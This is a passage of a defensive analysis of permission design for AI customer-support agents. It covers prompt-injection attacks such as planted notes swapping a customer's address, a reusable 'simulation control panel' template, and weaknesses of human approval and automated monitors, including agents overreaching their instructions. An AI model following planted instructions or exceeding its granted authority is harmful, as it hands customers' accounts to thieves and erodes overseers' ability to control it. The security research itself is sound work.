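CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents that do banking, travel and office work, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026), drawing on published figures, describes CaMeL's completion rate as very low and estimates that CaMeL and another design take roughly three to nine times as long as an unprotected agent. The difference between the two accounts may come from the choice of model, since CaMeL needs one that writes correct programs.

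A second paper from 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes six ways to build agents, all meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering an important action once an agent has read it. In one example, from customer service, a buyer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The system turns the question into a database search, then deletes the buyer's message before the model writes the reply, so the instruction can't affect the price.

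In the simplest of the six patterns, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. A shop could use this to send Ana to the settings page, where she would log in and change the address herself, so the agent would not need permission to change it. This might be slightly less convenient for customers who can log in, and it wouldn't help those who can't.

Later designs are meant to keep more of the agent's flexibility. AgenTRIM divides tools into those that only read and those that change something. While the agent is only reading, it keeps all its reading tools. If it proposes reading and changing something in the same step, the software postpones the change. If it proposes only a change, a second language model checks whether the change fits a short summary of the task so far. If Ana has asked about a parcel, that model should reject a proposal to change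 her email address.

On AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks, AgenTRIM had the lowest attack success rate of the designs built into the test and completed more tasks than the unprotected agent. But a language model makes its final decision on a change, so it is not an outside check. The summary this model reads is partly based on what the tools returned, so a planted note could distort it. A swapped address may be especially hard to catch, because a change of address fits the task.

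Betser and colleagues also tested whether AgenTRIM would follow rules that require using a safety tool before certain actions, much as a shop might require an identity check. In 1,000 queries, it never took a restricted action without first using the required tool. An ordinary agent with the same tools never broke a rule either, but only about 15% of its uses of the safety tools were necessary. In a shop, such an agent would keep asking customers for unnecessary codes.

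*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and hides every tool the agent doesn't need for its next step. An adjustable penalty for risky tools lets a company choose how much task success to give up for safety.

The table shows how each design, used alone, would handle the attacks on Ana's account.

| Attack | Outside check | Customer-bound permission | Task-scoped permission | Planted text kept away from tools |
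|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with a story but no code | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped only if the permission requires proof | Not stopped |
| Ben gives Ana's account number | Stopped only if the check compares accounts | Stopped | Stopped only if the permission names Ben's account | Not stopped |
| Planted note while Ana asks about a parcel | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Planted note swaps Ana's new address | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped only if the permission fixes the address, as in PAuth | Stopped |
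| Thief who can read Ana's mailbox | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

A shop can combine these designs by permitting the agent to make only one change, which is to set the verified customer's address to the one that customer typed. This would stop every attacker except the thief who has access to Ana's mailbox, and stopping that thief requires stronger proof of identity.

### When the thief describes the task

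Noyan's system, PAuth and CaMeL are all designed on the assumption that the user's request shows what should happen. This assumption can fail in customer support, where the person making the request may be a thief. It is reasonable for a personal assistant, which works for the person giving the instructions.

Suppose a thief writes, "I'm Ana, please change my email to this new address." Noyan's classifier would treat this as a clear request and grant whatever permission it needs. PAuth would derive a rule that allows the thief's address, and CaMeL would write a program to save it. Each system would protect the thief's request from interference by anyone else. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier "will faithfully over-grant on a poisoned description", and the study did not test any such descriptions. Sharma and colleagues say that PAuth's security assumes, among other things, that the user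 carefully reviews every task. PAuth asks the user to approve any request that doesn't match the rule, and a thief would approve it.

Predicting what the account's owner would want doesn't solve this. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what data they would let a personal assistant share, then trained a system to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time, but only 66.9% when it had none of the person's earlier answers. That may be useful for an assistant that has its owner's earlier answers. For a shop, one wrong decision in seven would be far too many, and the system could be predicting the thief's wishes instead of Ana's without detecting it.

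A safer system separates what customers want from what they are entitled to. Surapani and colleagues similarly say that a system should decide both what authority is available and whether the text behind a request should be allowed to use it. In a shop, the model could match the customer's words to one item on a fixed list, such as "track a parcel" or "change email address". Ordinary software would then ask for the proof the company requires for that item, and nothing in the conversation could lower that requirement.

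Under this arrangement, the thief gains very little by lying about the task. If he describes a change of email address as a delivery question to avoid the stricter check, he receives permission only to read about a delivery. The danger returns if a permission is vague. Permission to "fix a problem with my account" could cover almost anything, including a change of email address.

### Showing the agent what authority costs

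A fixed list works less well when an agent discovers partway through a job that it needs more access. Elastic least privilege, the October 2026 proposal by Parkinson and colleagues, is meant for this situation. The agent borrows extra permissions for a limited time and pays for them from a budget that slowly refills. It can see the prices while it plans, so it can choose a cheaper tool or return a permission early. The price per minute is

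1 / (1 − φ) × the sum of (power × repetition)

over all the permissions it has borrowed. In the paper's example, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. Repetition starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The symbol φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains.

The main combination the software forbids comes from Meta's Rule of Two: untrusted text, sensitive data and the ability to change something. Once the agent has read Ana's message and opened her record, it has the first two. That makes φ two-thirds and triples the price, so a borrowed permission to read her record costs 3 units a minute. Changing her email address would complete the combination, so the software would refuse it at any price.

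The shop would therefore need an approved exception or a trusted way to hand the job to a separate session. The shop could limit the handover to Ana's verified account number and the address she typed, which would also exclude the delivery note.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simulation, which they say is not an empirical result. A planted instruction leads a coding agent to collect a user's private code. The agent opens eight private repositories before its budget runs out, and it keeps access to them for 11 to 18 minutes. The ban on the forbidden combination stops it from publishing the code. The researchers note that a leak can take only seconds, so a budget is poor protection for data that nobody can make secret again.

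Showing prices to the agent is the only part of the proposal with experimental support. In the experiment on tool choice, Parkinson and colleagues gave each tool labels that included a cost from 1 to 10. With the labels alone, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool too early in 19.1% of scenarios, down from 38.4%. But much of this improvement was only delay, because the model often used the powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once.

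Qwen3.5-397B completed 18.8% of scenarios without any powerful tool, and showing it the costs raised this share to only 21.5%. An instruction to use the least powerful tool raised it to 39.5%, and the instruction and costs together raised it to 51.1%. For GPT-5.2, the instruction worked slightly better alone (68.9%) than with the costs (65.8%). Labels showing each tool's response time did not reduce the early use of powerful tools in any of the eight models, so the information about privilege mattered, not just the extra text.

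This experiment suggests that visible costs can make an honest agent somewhat more careful, but it had no budget, no expiring permissions and no attacker. An agent following a thief's instructions may ignore the costs, and then only the enforced limits would help.

### What the limits cost

The measured costs vary widely, and they come from different tests.

| Design | Effect on tasks | Time or money |
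|---|---|---|
| Handwritten limits on actions and records | No legitimate requests refused | About 2 milliseconds per request, or 14 to 24 with a separate policy program |
| Permissions predicted from the task | 21% of tasks lacked a permission | Not measured |
| PAuth | 29% of tasks interrupted the user before rewriting | $0.002 to $0.038 per task for each server |
| AgenTRIM | More tasks completed than without it | 1.85 times the delay and twice the cost |
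| CaMeL | 77% of tasks completed, against 84% without it | Roughly three to nine times the delay |

Customers won't notice the 24 milliseconds that an outside check adds, so delay is rarely a good reason to avoid one. They are more likely to notice a design that makes several extra calls to a language model. With AgenTRIM, for example, a reply that normally takes five seconds would take about nine.

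*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) found that checking actions against a policy shortened test runs by 208 seconds, because agents spent less time trying out tools. In one scenario, shortening the list of tools cut unsafe actions from 40% of runs to none, though task success fell by 10%. Measures against prompt injection reduced unsafe behavior only from 90% of runs to about half.

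Wrongful refusals could be a much bigger problem. If a shop handled 1,000 requests a day with Noyan's system, about 210 would lack a permission they needed. Staff would have to deal with those requests, or the customers would go without help. The shop could reduce the number by setting the system to grant permissions more freely, but then more tasks would receive permissions they didn't need.

Agents also differ in how they react to a refusal. After the software blocked a bad request in Hagverdiyev's experiment, one model always made a safe next choice, while another did so about 54% of the time. A safe choice could mean doing nothing, so even the first model may have left the user's task unfinished.

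Someone also has to write the policies, which is difficult. When Hagverdiyev had Claude review all 128 scenarios twice, the two reviews differed on which actions were harmful in 24 scenarios, and a person had to go through the differences. Noyan wrote three rules against dangerous combinations of permissions. Without exceptions for particular departments, the rules took effect in seven of 100 test tasks, and in six of those they removed a permission that the classifier had been right to grant. The department that looked after customers needed an exception to one rule because its work included emailing renewal offers based on company records.

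A shop can set narrow permissions more easily than a company with agents in every department. With twenty kinds of request and fifteen permissions, it has 300 yes-or-no decisions to make, and it can test each one before launch. It will have to revisit them when it adds a tool or changes a policy. But no set of permissions gives Ana a way to prove who she is after she loses access to her old mailbox.

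## Account recovery and human approval

If Ana has lost access to the mailbox on file and has no other way to log in, the agent cannot act under her authority. A person or system has to decide whether she owns the account, using weaker evidence than a login. This makes recovery the hardest case for narrow permissions. In most established recovery methods, though, ordinary software makes that decision using evidence the customer set up before losing access.

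### The methods NIST recognizes

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define account recovery narrowly. A customer who has forgotten her password but can still prove her identity in another registered way is only adding a new login method. Recovery begins when she has lost what the account normally requires. NIST writes these rules for US government services, so a shop doesn't have to follow them, but it can compare its own rules with them. NIST recognizes four methods:

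- With a saved recovery code, the customer receives a long random code in advance and keeps it offline, perhaps on paper. It works once.
- With an issued recovery code, software sends at least six digits to an address or phone number already on the account. The code expires after 10 minutes by text or phone call, 24 hours by email, and 21 days by post within most of the United States.
- With a recovery contact, software sends the code to a friend or relative whom the customer named earlier, and that person passes it on.
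- With repeated identity proofing, the customer goes through the original identity check again, for example by showing a passport. This works only if the company checked her identity in the first place.

One code is enough if the account has only basic login and its owner never went through an identity check. If the account has two-factor login, NIST requires two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor the customer still has, or a repeat identity check.

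If software allows five guesses at a six-digit code per account, a thief who tries 10,000 accounts has about a 5% chance of getting into even one. He could expect to take over about five if the accounts were instead guarded by an AI agent with GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate for direct attacks.

The company must also tell the account owner about every recovery. NIST requires companies to support at least two notification addresses per account, and the notice must explain how to object. If the only electronic address is the one that received the recovery code, the company must also send a letter. The letter helps when a thief controls the owner's email and can delete the warning. But a notice that arrives after the thief has logged in only limits the damage.

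### Waiting periods

Large platforms give the owner time to act on the notice. Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed* describes a hold of a few hours to several days on unusual requests. During the hold, Google alerts the owner, who can deny the request. The hold may be longer for accounts with two-factor login. According to Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in*, a customer with no trusted device and too few other proofs of identity may wait "several days or more", and activity on any device already signed in to the account cancels the request.

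Microsoft waits much longer. Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?* explains that a removed login method keeps working for 30 days, and the owner can use it to cancel the removal. If someone replaces all the contact details at once, the account is restricted for 30 days, according to its *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?*.

If an owner has a 30% chance each day of seeing the notice, a thief has about an 8% chance (0.7⁷) of getting through a seven-day wait unnoticed. The wait gives almost no protection to a dormant account whose owner never looks, such as the old White House account on Instagram. It can also work against the owner. A thief who holds her unlocked phone could cancel her recovery request at Apple, and a login method that a thief added to a Microsoft account would presumably keep working for 30 days after the owner removed it.

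The delay is hard on honest customers too. Afghann (2025), in *Forgot password cannot recover reset password waiting period*, asked on Apple's forum how long a family would have to wait after a child forgot a password and the recovery phone number was out of date. Another user quoted Apple's help page, which says that contacting support can't shorten the wait, so a thief can't shorten it by deceiving support staff either.

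| Method | Honest customers it shuts out | How an impostor could still pass | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved code | Those who lost it or never saved it | Finds the paper or a photograph of it | Software |
| Code to an address on file | Those who lost the mailbox or number, or moved house | Controls the mailbox, swaps the SIM card or shares the home | Software |
| Recovery contact | Those who named nobody or can't reach the contact | Deceives the contact, or is the contact | The contact, then software |
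| Repeated identity proofing | Those whose identity the company never checked, or who have no documents | Uses forged documents or a faked selfie | Trained staff or specialized software |
| Waiting period with notice | Those who need the account at once | Picks an owner who won't see the notice | Software |

Recovery contacts rely on the judgment of someone who knows the customer. Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* describes how the locked-out customer receives a number that lasts 15 minutes and gives it to the contact, who must pick it out of three. A contact who guesses without speaking to anyone has a one in three chance of being right. The customer can't add a contact while locked out, and a new contact can't help for the first seven days, so a thief who briefly gets into an account can't immediately use an accomplice to get back in. Apple's recovery contacts can only pass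 on a code and can't see anything in the account.

### What recovery requires of an agent

For most of these methods, an agent needs no power to change accounts. It can find out what the customer still has, explain the options, and call a tool that sends a code to an address on file. Software then checks the code, starts any waiting period, and opens a page where the customer chooses a new password. The agent's only privilege over the account is to start a recovery, which it could hold permanently and for every customer, because a thief who completely deceives the agent causes only an unwanted message. The company would still have to limit how often anyone can start a recovery, or pranksters could send owners so many notices that the owners stopped reading them.

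Microsoft already restricts its human support staff in this way. They may not send password reset links or change account details, and can do only what customers can do themselves with the online forms. A very large company therefore runs account recovery without giving support staff standing privileges over logins. As a result, Microsoft says on its help page that it "cannot help" customers who have turned on two-step verification and lost every backup method.

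Other companies have made similar choices. IDPro, an association for digital identity professionals, cites Reddit as a site where someone who loses the password, the second login factor and the backup codes loses the account permanently. According to SlashGear's *Lost Your Apple ID Recovery Key?*, Apple customers who create an optional recovery key give up the ordinary recovery process, so they are permanently locked out if they lose both the key and every trusted device. None of these sources includes figures on how many owners lose their accounts this way.

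Some steps need judgment. Someone has to decide whether a face matches a passport photograph, but the company can give that job to a separate team or program that returns only a yes or no. The support agent would collect the images but couldn't record the result itself. Deciding how suspicious a request is also takes judgment when the company varies the waiting period by risk, as Google does. A mistake there changes the wait by a few days but doesn't by itself hand over the account.

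Some customers can't use any of the standard recovery methods. NIST lets an organization add its own method, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", if it analyzes the risk and documents the method. A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organization that manages the logins. "Agent" here probably means an employee, though the wording doesn't exclude an AI system. NIST's requirements for each type of account don't mention these added methods, so it is unclear whether a conversation could replace a code or only supplement one.

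Ana's shop never checked her passport, and she never named a recovery contact. The shop does have her address, so software could mail her a code, though NIST would want the shop to have confirmed the address with an earlier code. The letter would take a few days to arrive, and sending it would require no judgment. A former partner who still lived there could intercept it. The shop would have to decide whether to believe Ana's story only if she had moved and couldn't get the letter, and many companies would leave that decision to an employee.

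### Where the 93% figure comes from

The usual advice for refunds and other risky actions is also to have a person approve them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate as a reason to doubt such approvals. That rate comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 article about Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The article mentions the rate in passing and doesn't give the number of users, the period, or the share of requests that were dangerous. It also introduces a feature that replaces most approval requests with an automated check, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the weakness of human approval.

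A later article, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. They may pay more attention to a plan because it arrives less often and covers more, or they may have stronger opinions about how to write their software.

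The figure is even weaker evidence about customer support. A programmer approves work that he asked for, on his own files, whereas a support reviewer would be approving customers' requests as a job, usually without knowing the customer.

### How well reviewers catch bad actions

A better test is to insert a dangerous request and see whether the reviewer stops it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were in a study about coding. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

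The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People guarding their own files might do better. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The decline during a session is still a bad sign for support, where a reviewer might approve requests all day.

The automated check isn't a full substitute for human approval. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, while blocking only 0.4% of ordinary actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the text the agent reads, so instructions planted in that text don't reach it. But in customer support, the user may be an account thief, and the check would then compare the agent's actions with the thief's requests. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to working systems.

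People also approve dubious actions when they get fewer requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and passed on only ten, including all seven that overreached. This group approved 46% of the seven. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, since ten decisions are not many.

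Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed. Without that action, the first group's approval rate falls to about 32%. But around a third of that group let the assistant read private messages or bank transactions that it had not been told to open.

A third group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions referred to them. A shop that writes "ask an employee" beside every difficult privilege could likewise end up approving many overreaching actions.

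Frequent approval requests can also lead users to restore standing privileges. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported clicking "Always Allow" just to make requests go away, and only three read them carefully. Anthropic found that almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created permanent rules for running commands, nearly all of them broad enough to permit almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and in 31 the request didn't show the user what the command would do. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) logged or audited their agents' actions.

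### What the reviewer sees

Suppose Ana asks to change the email address on her account, and a planted delivery note causes the AI agent to replace her new address with a thief's. An employee sees the request. Ana has passed her identity check, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The employee could catch the swap only by learning that the address came from the note rather than from Ana.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether a better approval screen helps people catch requests that break a user's instructions. Eighty volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which broke the instructions. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the bad requests. When the screen also showed the original instructions and a full chronological log, they approved 32.5%. Another version gave the same facts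 but stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence, with links to the evidence, and they approved 24.2%. The extra information fairly clearly helped, but the further improvement from organizing it could be due to chance.

Reviewers approved 91.7% of legitimate requests with the ordinary prompt and 85.8% with the best screen. Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, ten of them from thieves. At these rates, reviewers using the ordinary prompt would approve five or six of the thefts and refuse about 80 honest customers. With the best screen, they would approve two or three thefts and refuse about 140 honest customers, or about 19 more for each additional theft prevented. Real reviewers see very few thieves, so they would probably approve more requests from both thieves and honest customers.

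The best screen also depends on software that traces where each piece of data came from. Hossain and colleagues found that their version detected 89% of violations, so the reviewer would never see some of them.

An employee who reads only the agent's summary is in a much weaker position. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic jobs to do with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one, a hidden note in a résumé biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong, and in some scenarios experts did worse than others. Participants hadn't been asked to look for fraud, so trained reviewers might notice more. Either way, the approval screen should be based on the record of tool calls, not on the agent's account.

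Even with a good screen, an employee's approval adds little if the employee has only the date of birth and story that the agent received. Approval is more useful when the employee can check something the person in the chat doesn't control, for example by phoning the number that was on the account last year.

### When the company wrongly says no

Strict rules move some of the harm from theft victims to honest customers who can't prove who they are. A company can compare the two. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is an impostor, *T* the cost of giving the account to a thief, and *L* the cost to a real owner of losing it. Granting the request costs *p* × *T* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*) × *L*. Refusal is therefore the better choice when

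*p* > *L* / (*L* + *T*)

If a takeover costs $450 and losing a shop account costs its owner $50, the company should refuse when the chance of an impostor is above 10%. For an account on which someone runs a business, *L* may be as large as *T*, and refusing at 10% would do more harm than good.

*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how large that loss can be. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. Meta's systems flagged the accounts for fraud, and a week after she appealed, Meta told her it would permanently delete everything and she could not ask for another review. Another user, Athenia Rodney, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees, but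 made no progress until *The New York Times* intervened. TechRadar's *It feels almost sick to me* reports that Jasmine Ault lost 20 years of photographs and contacts and could reach only Meta's AI chatbots.

These cases are mainly wrongful bans, not failed identity checks, and journalists pick striking ones. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition for human review of appeals, but that doesn't show how many bans were mistaken. A Meta spokesman told the *Times* that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the paper asked about. Even if that is right, a lower error rate doesn't solve Rodney's problem, which was that she couldn't get her evidence to anyone who would act on it.

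A company can usually reverse a wrongful refusal, unlike a wrongful grant. An owner who gets her account back after three weeks has lost three weeks, but nobody can make a thief forget the messages he has read. The company can reverse a refusal only while the account still exists, so deleting it soon after a failed appeal removes that option. Temporary limits also reduce the burden of caution on owners. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, a user who can't confirm her identity with a device or security key registered for at least a week may have to wait seven days for certain sensitive actions. A shop could likewise let Ana back in but hide her saved cards for a month.

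If the software refuses a customer, the customer still needs a way to reach an employee, and thieves will use that route too. The employee doesn't need the power to open the account immediately, because approval could start a waiting period and send notices to every address on file. If the employee believed a thief, the owner would still have some time to object.

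## How much evidence would justify a standing privilege

A shop can decide on each privilege separately, without deciding whether its agent is trustworthy in general. For example, it might decide whether the agent may pay refunds of up to $40 to any customer, at any hour, without a further check. To do that, the shop can estimate how much harm thieves would cause without the check and compare it with the staff time the check would take and the customers it would drive away.

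### Expected loss

The expected loss from a privilege in one month is

*A* × *s* × *H*

where *A* is the number of hostile attempts, *s* is the attack success rate and *H* is the harm from one success. As an illustration, 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 0.1% and a harm of $400 give ten successes and a loss of $4,000. If a check that stopped all ten cost $1,000 a month, the shop should add it. If the check cost $20,000, the shop would do better without it. *H* has to include what customers lose, because most of the harm from a stolen account falls on its owner. A shop that counts only its own costs will grant too many privileges.

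The scope of a privilege affects both *A* and *H*. An agent that can edit any record attracts attempts on every customer's account. Limiting its permission to the record of the customer it is serving leaves only the thieves who can pass the identity check as someone else. Removing the most damaging actions lowers *H*.

Speed of detection matters because a thief who finds a working method will probably repeat it until the company notices. The loss is then

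*r* × *d* × *H*

where *r* is the number of successes a day and *d* is the number of days before the company stops them. In the Instagram breach, *r* averaged about 460 over 44 days. If the takeovers had come at an even pace, stopping them after one day would have saved about 98% of the accounts.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers make *n* independent attacks on an agent and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *s*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *s* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this rule to a 1983 paper and calculates that ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials with no successful attack.

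| Clean trials | Highest rate still plausible | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate | Chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 99.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 39% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 5% |

A company with 3,000 clean trials therefore can't rule out ten takeovers a month if it faces 10,000 hostile attempts a month. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the trials don't show that. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 0.16%.

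Clean records are especially weak evidence about rare failures. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no failures. This result favors a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

Skilled attackers can provide the same evidence with far fewer trials. In an illustrative example from Kaur, a team of attackers breaks 90% of weak agents but only 10% of strong ones. If the team fails against an unknown agent, the odds that the agent is strong rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts that made weak agents fail 0.1% of the time and strong ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But if the team breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of which kind it faced. A company that hires attackers should therefore ask how they did against other agents, including some that are known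 to be weak.

Many takeovers need several steps, such as learning the owner's date of birth, passing the identity check and then changing the address. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what separate tests of each step prove about the whole sequence. In its example, a task has four steps, and testers try each one ten times without success. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, this record shows with 97.5% confidence that the chance of a complete success stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the attacker keeps the progress already made, the record supports that limit for only ten attempts.

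A shop can get more assurance from the same tests by ending the session after a failed check and cancelling everything the person had proved so far. A thief would still know whatever they had learned, such as the customer's date of birth.

### Why real attacks break the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test, but attackers choose their inputs. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. On the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of attempts succeeded. But successes on every model kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants were not running out of ideas.

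Thieves can also reuse an attack that works. When the organizers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. A company that used the 0.5% in its calculation would expect 50 successes in 10,000 attempts, but it would see 5,000 if thieves shared one text that worked half the time.

Some attacks also work well beyond the case they were written for. One contestant wrote a template that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real thief often would not. But a thief who attacks a shop's agent can learn much of this by opening an account and chatting with the agent.

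Reusing attack stories also reduces the number of independent trials. Suppose a company runs 3,000 attacks made by rewording 30 basic stories. If the versions of each story tend to succeed or fail together, the company has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

Updates cause a different problem, because a clean record describes the agent as it was before the update. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how much can be learned about a changed agent from old records. They logged 7,200 runs of an agent that worked through a computer's command line, then considered adding a filter that would refuse risky actions and let the agent try something else. They tested two versions of the filter but could not tell from the log alone whether either was safe enough, because the agent had never faced a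 refusal and its response was unknown. They were able to decide for both versions by rerunning only the affected cases from saved copies of the system, which took half as many calls to the agent as a full live test.

The same approach can reduce the amount of testing a new model needs. The company runs the new model on the recorded inputs. The old evidence still counts where the new model acts as its predecessor did, and the other cases need fresh tests. This works only if the company knows the model has changed, and Zhao and colleagues note that the model behind a fixed name can change without announcement. The company also has to keep the right records. When the log didn't include the step at which the harm occurred, the highest harm rate consistent with the evidence rose by up to 2.5 times.

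More testing before launch can't solve all of this, because no finite test can rule out an attacker who stays inactive until the agent has passed, as Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*. Singh also reports that continued monitoring with the power to shut the agent down cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, partly by stopping the agent's work.

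### A small refund and a change of login email

All the inputs in this comparison are illustrative. The shop will accept a loss of $4,000 a month from each privilege. It divides that amount by *A* × *H* to get the highest success rate it can tolerate, then divides 3 by that rate to get the number of clean trials it needs.

| | Refund of up to $40 | Change of login email |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts a month | 10,000 | 10,000 |
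| Harm from one success | $40 | $400 |
| Highest acceptable success rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Clean independent trials needed | 300 | 3,000 |
| Monthly loss if thieves share a method that works half the time | $200,000 | $2 million |

If the trials were independent and representative, a shop could gather enough evidence to justify both privileges, since it could run 3,000 automated attacks on a test system fairly cheaply. The difference between the two privileges becomes much larger when those assumptions fail.

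Suppose the shop's software limits daily refunds and address changes so that thieves can get at most 50 of either on top of the honest ones. False refunds then cost at most $2,000 a day. If the shop's accountant notices the higher total and stops the refunds within two days, the shop loses at most $4,000, which it has already decided to accept. Because this limit holds even if every attack succeeds, the shop needs very little evidence about the model before letting it issue refunds.

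The same limit on address changes allows losses of $20,000 a day, and the shop would have to stop them within about five hours to stay under $4,000. It would probably take longer, because a stolen account may look normal until its owner tries to log in, whereas a false refund appears in the shop's accounts the same day. After 44 days, the time Meta took to discover its breach, the loss would be $880,000. The shop could set a lower limit, but some honest customers would then have to wait to change their addresses.

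An outside check can do more to justify the email-change privilege than further testing can. In the earlier waiting-period example, delaying the change by a week and notifying the owner let only about 8% of thieves through. To show the same improvement by testing the agent alone, a shop would need about 36,000 clean trials instead of 3,000. The check also keeps working after someone discovers a reusable way to fool the agent, though a thief who controls the old mailbox can delete the notice.

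The evidence needed for either privilege depends heavily on the company. If a stolen account costs its owner $10,000 in savings, the acceptable success rate for attacks falls to 0.004%, and the company needs 75,000 clean trials. A small club that faces 50 hostile attempts a month, with $400 of harm per success, could tolerate a 20% success rate. But the number of attempts could rise sharply after one success, as it probably did when instructions for the Instagram attack spread on Telegram.

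### Tests that would change minds

Five kinds of evidence would help settle whether agents can earn broad privileges. Some of them already exist in part.

| Test | Result that would favor broad permissions | Result that would favor narrow ones | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and agents face the same impostors | Agents give away fewer accounts without turning away more owners | Agents give away more, or one story works on every copy | No public study |
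| Anyone can attack an agent for a large prize | Nobody wins after many skilled attempts | Someone finds a method that works on any account | Yes, but mostly with simulated tools |
| Companies publish failures along with the number of requests handled | Losses stay low, including after updates | Long quiet periods end in large losses | Almost never |
| A company raises limits on amount and speed in stages | Losses stay low at each stage | Losses jump when the limits rise | Companies stage releases, but rarely publish the losses |
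| The same agent works under broad and narrow permissions | Losses are similar, and the broad version helps more customers | The narrow version prevents losses and helps as many customers | Yes, in simulations |

A comparison of people and agents would need many more trials than the 50 calls the Princeton researchers made to phone companies. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 2.5%, researchers would need to send about 900 hostile requests to the staff and another 900 to the agent.

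Paid attack tests have so far offered modest rewards. The competition with 464 contestants had $40,000 in prizes, and the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* paid $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. The Instagram hackers claimed to have taken usernames worth more than half a million dollars. In a more convincing test, a company would open a few accounts that its working support agent could access, pay anyone who took one over, and publish the number of attempts. If nobody won a large prize in a year despite serious attempts, that would be good evidence that the agent and its checks were secure together. To learn about the model alone, the company would have to run the same contest on a copy without the checks.

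*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a system built mainly by researchers at the AI search company Perplexity, comes closest to a trial of limits on amount and speed. It uses records of past honest tasks to estimate how many tool calls and changes each kind of task normally involves, then sets limits that about 95% of those tasks would have stayed within. If the agent goes over one of these limits, the system holds its next action and prompts it to reconsider. The system also takes limits from the user's request, such as a maximum of $200 per transfer, and blocks any action that exceeds them.

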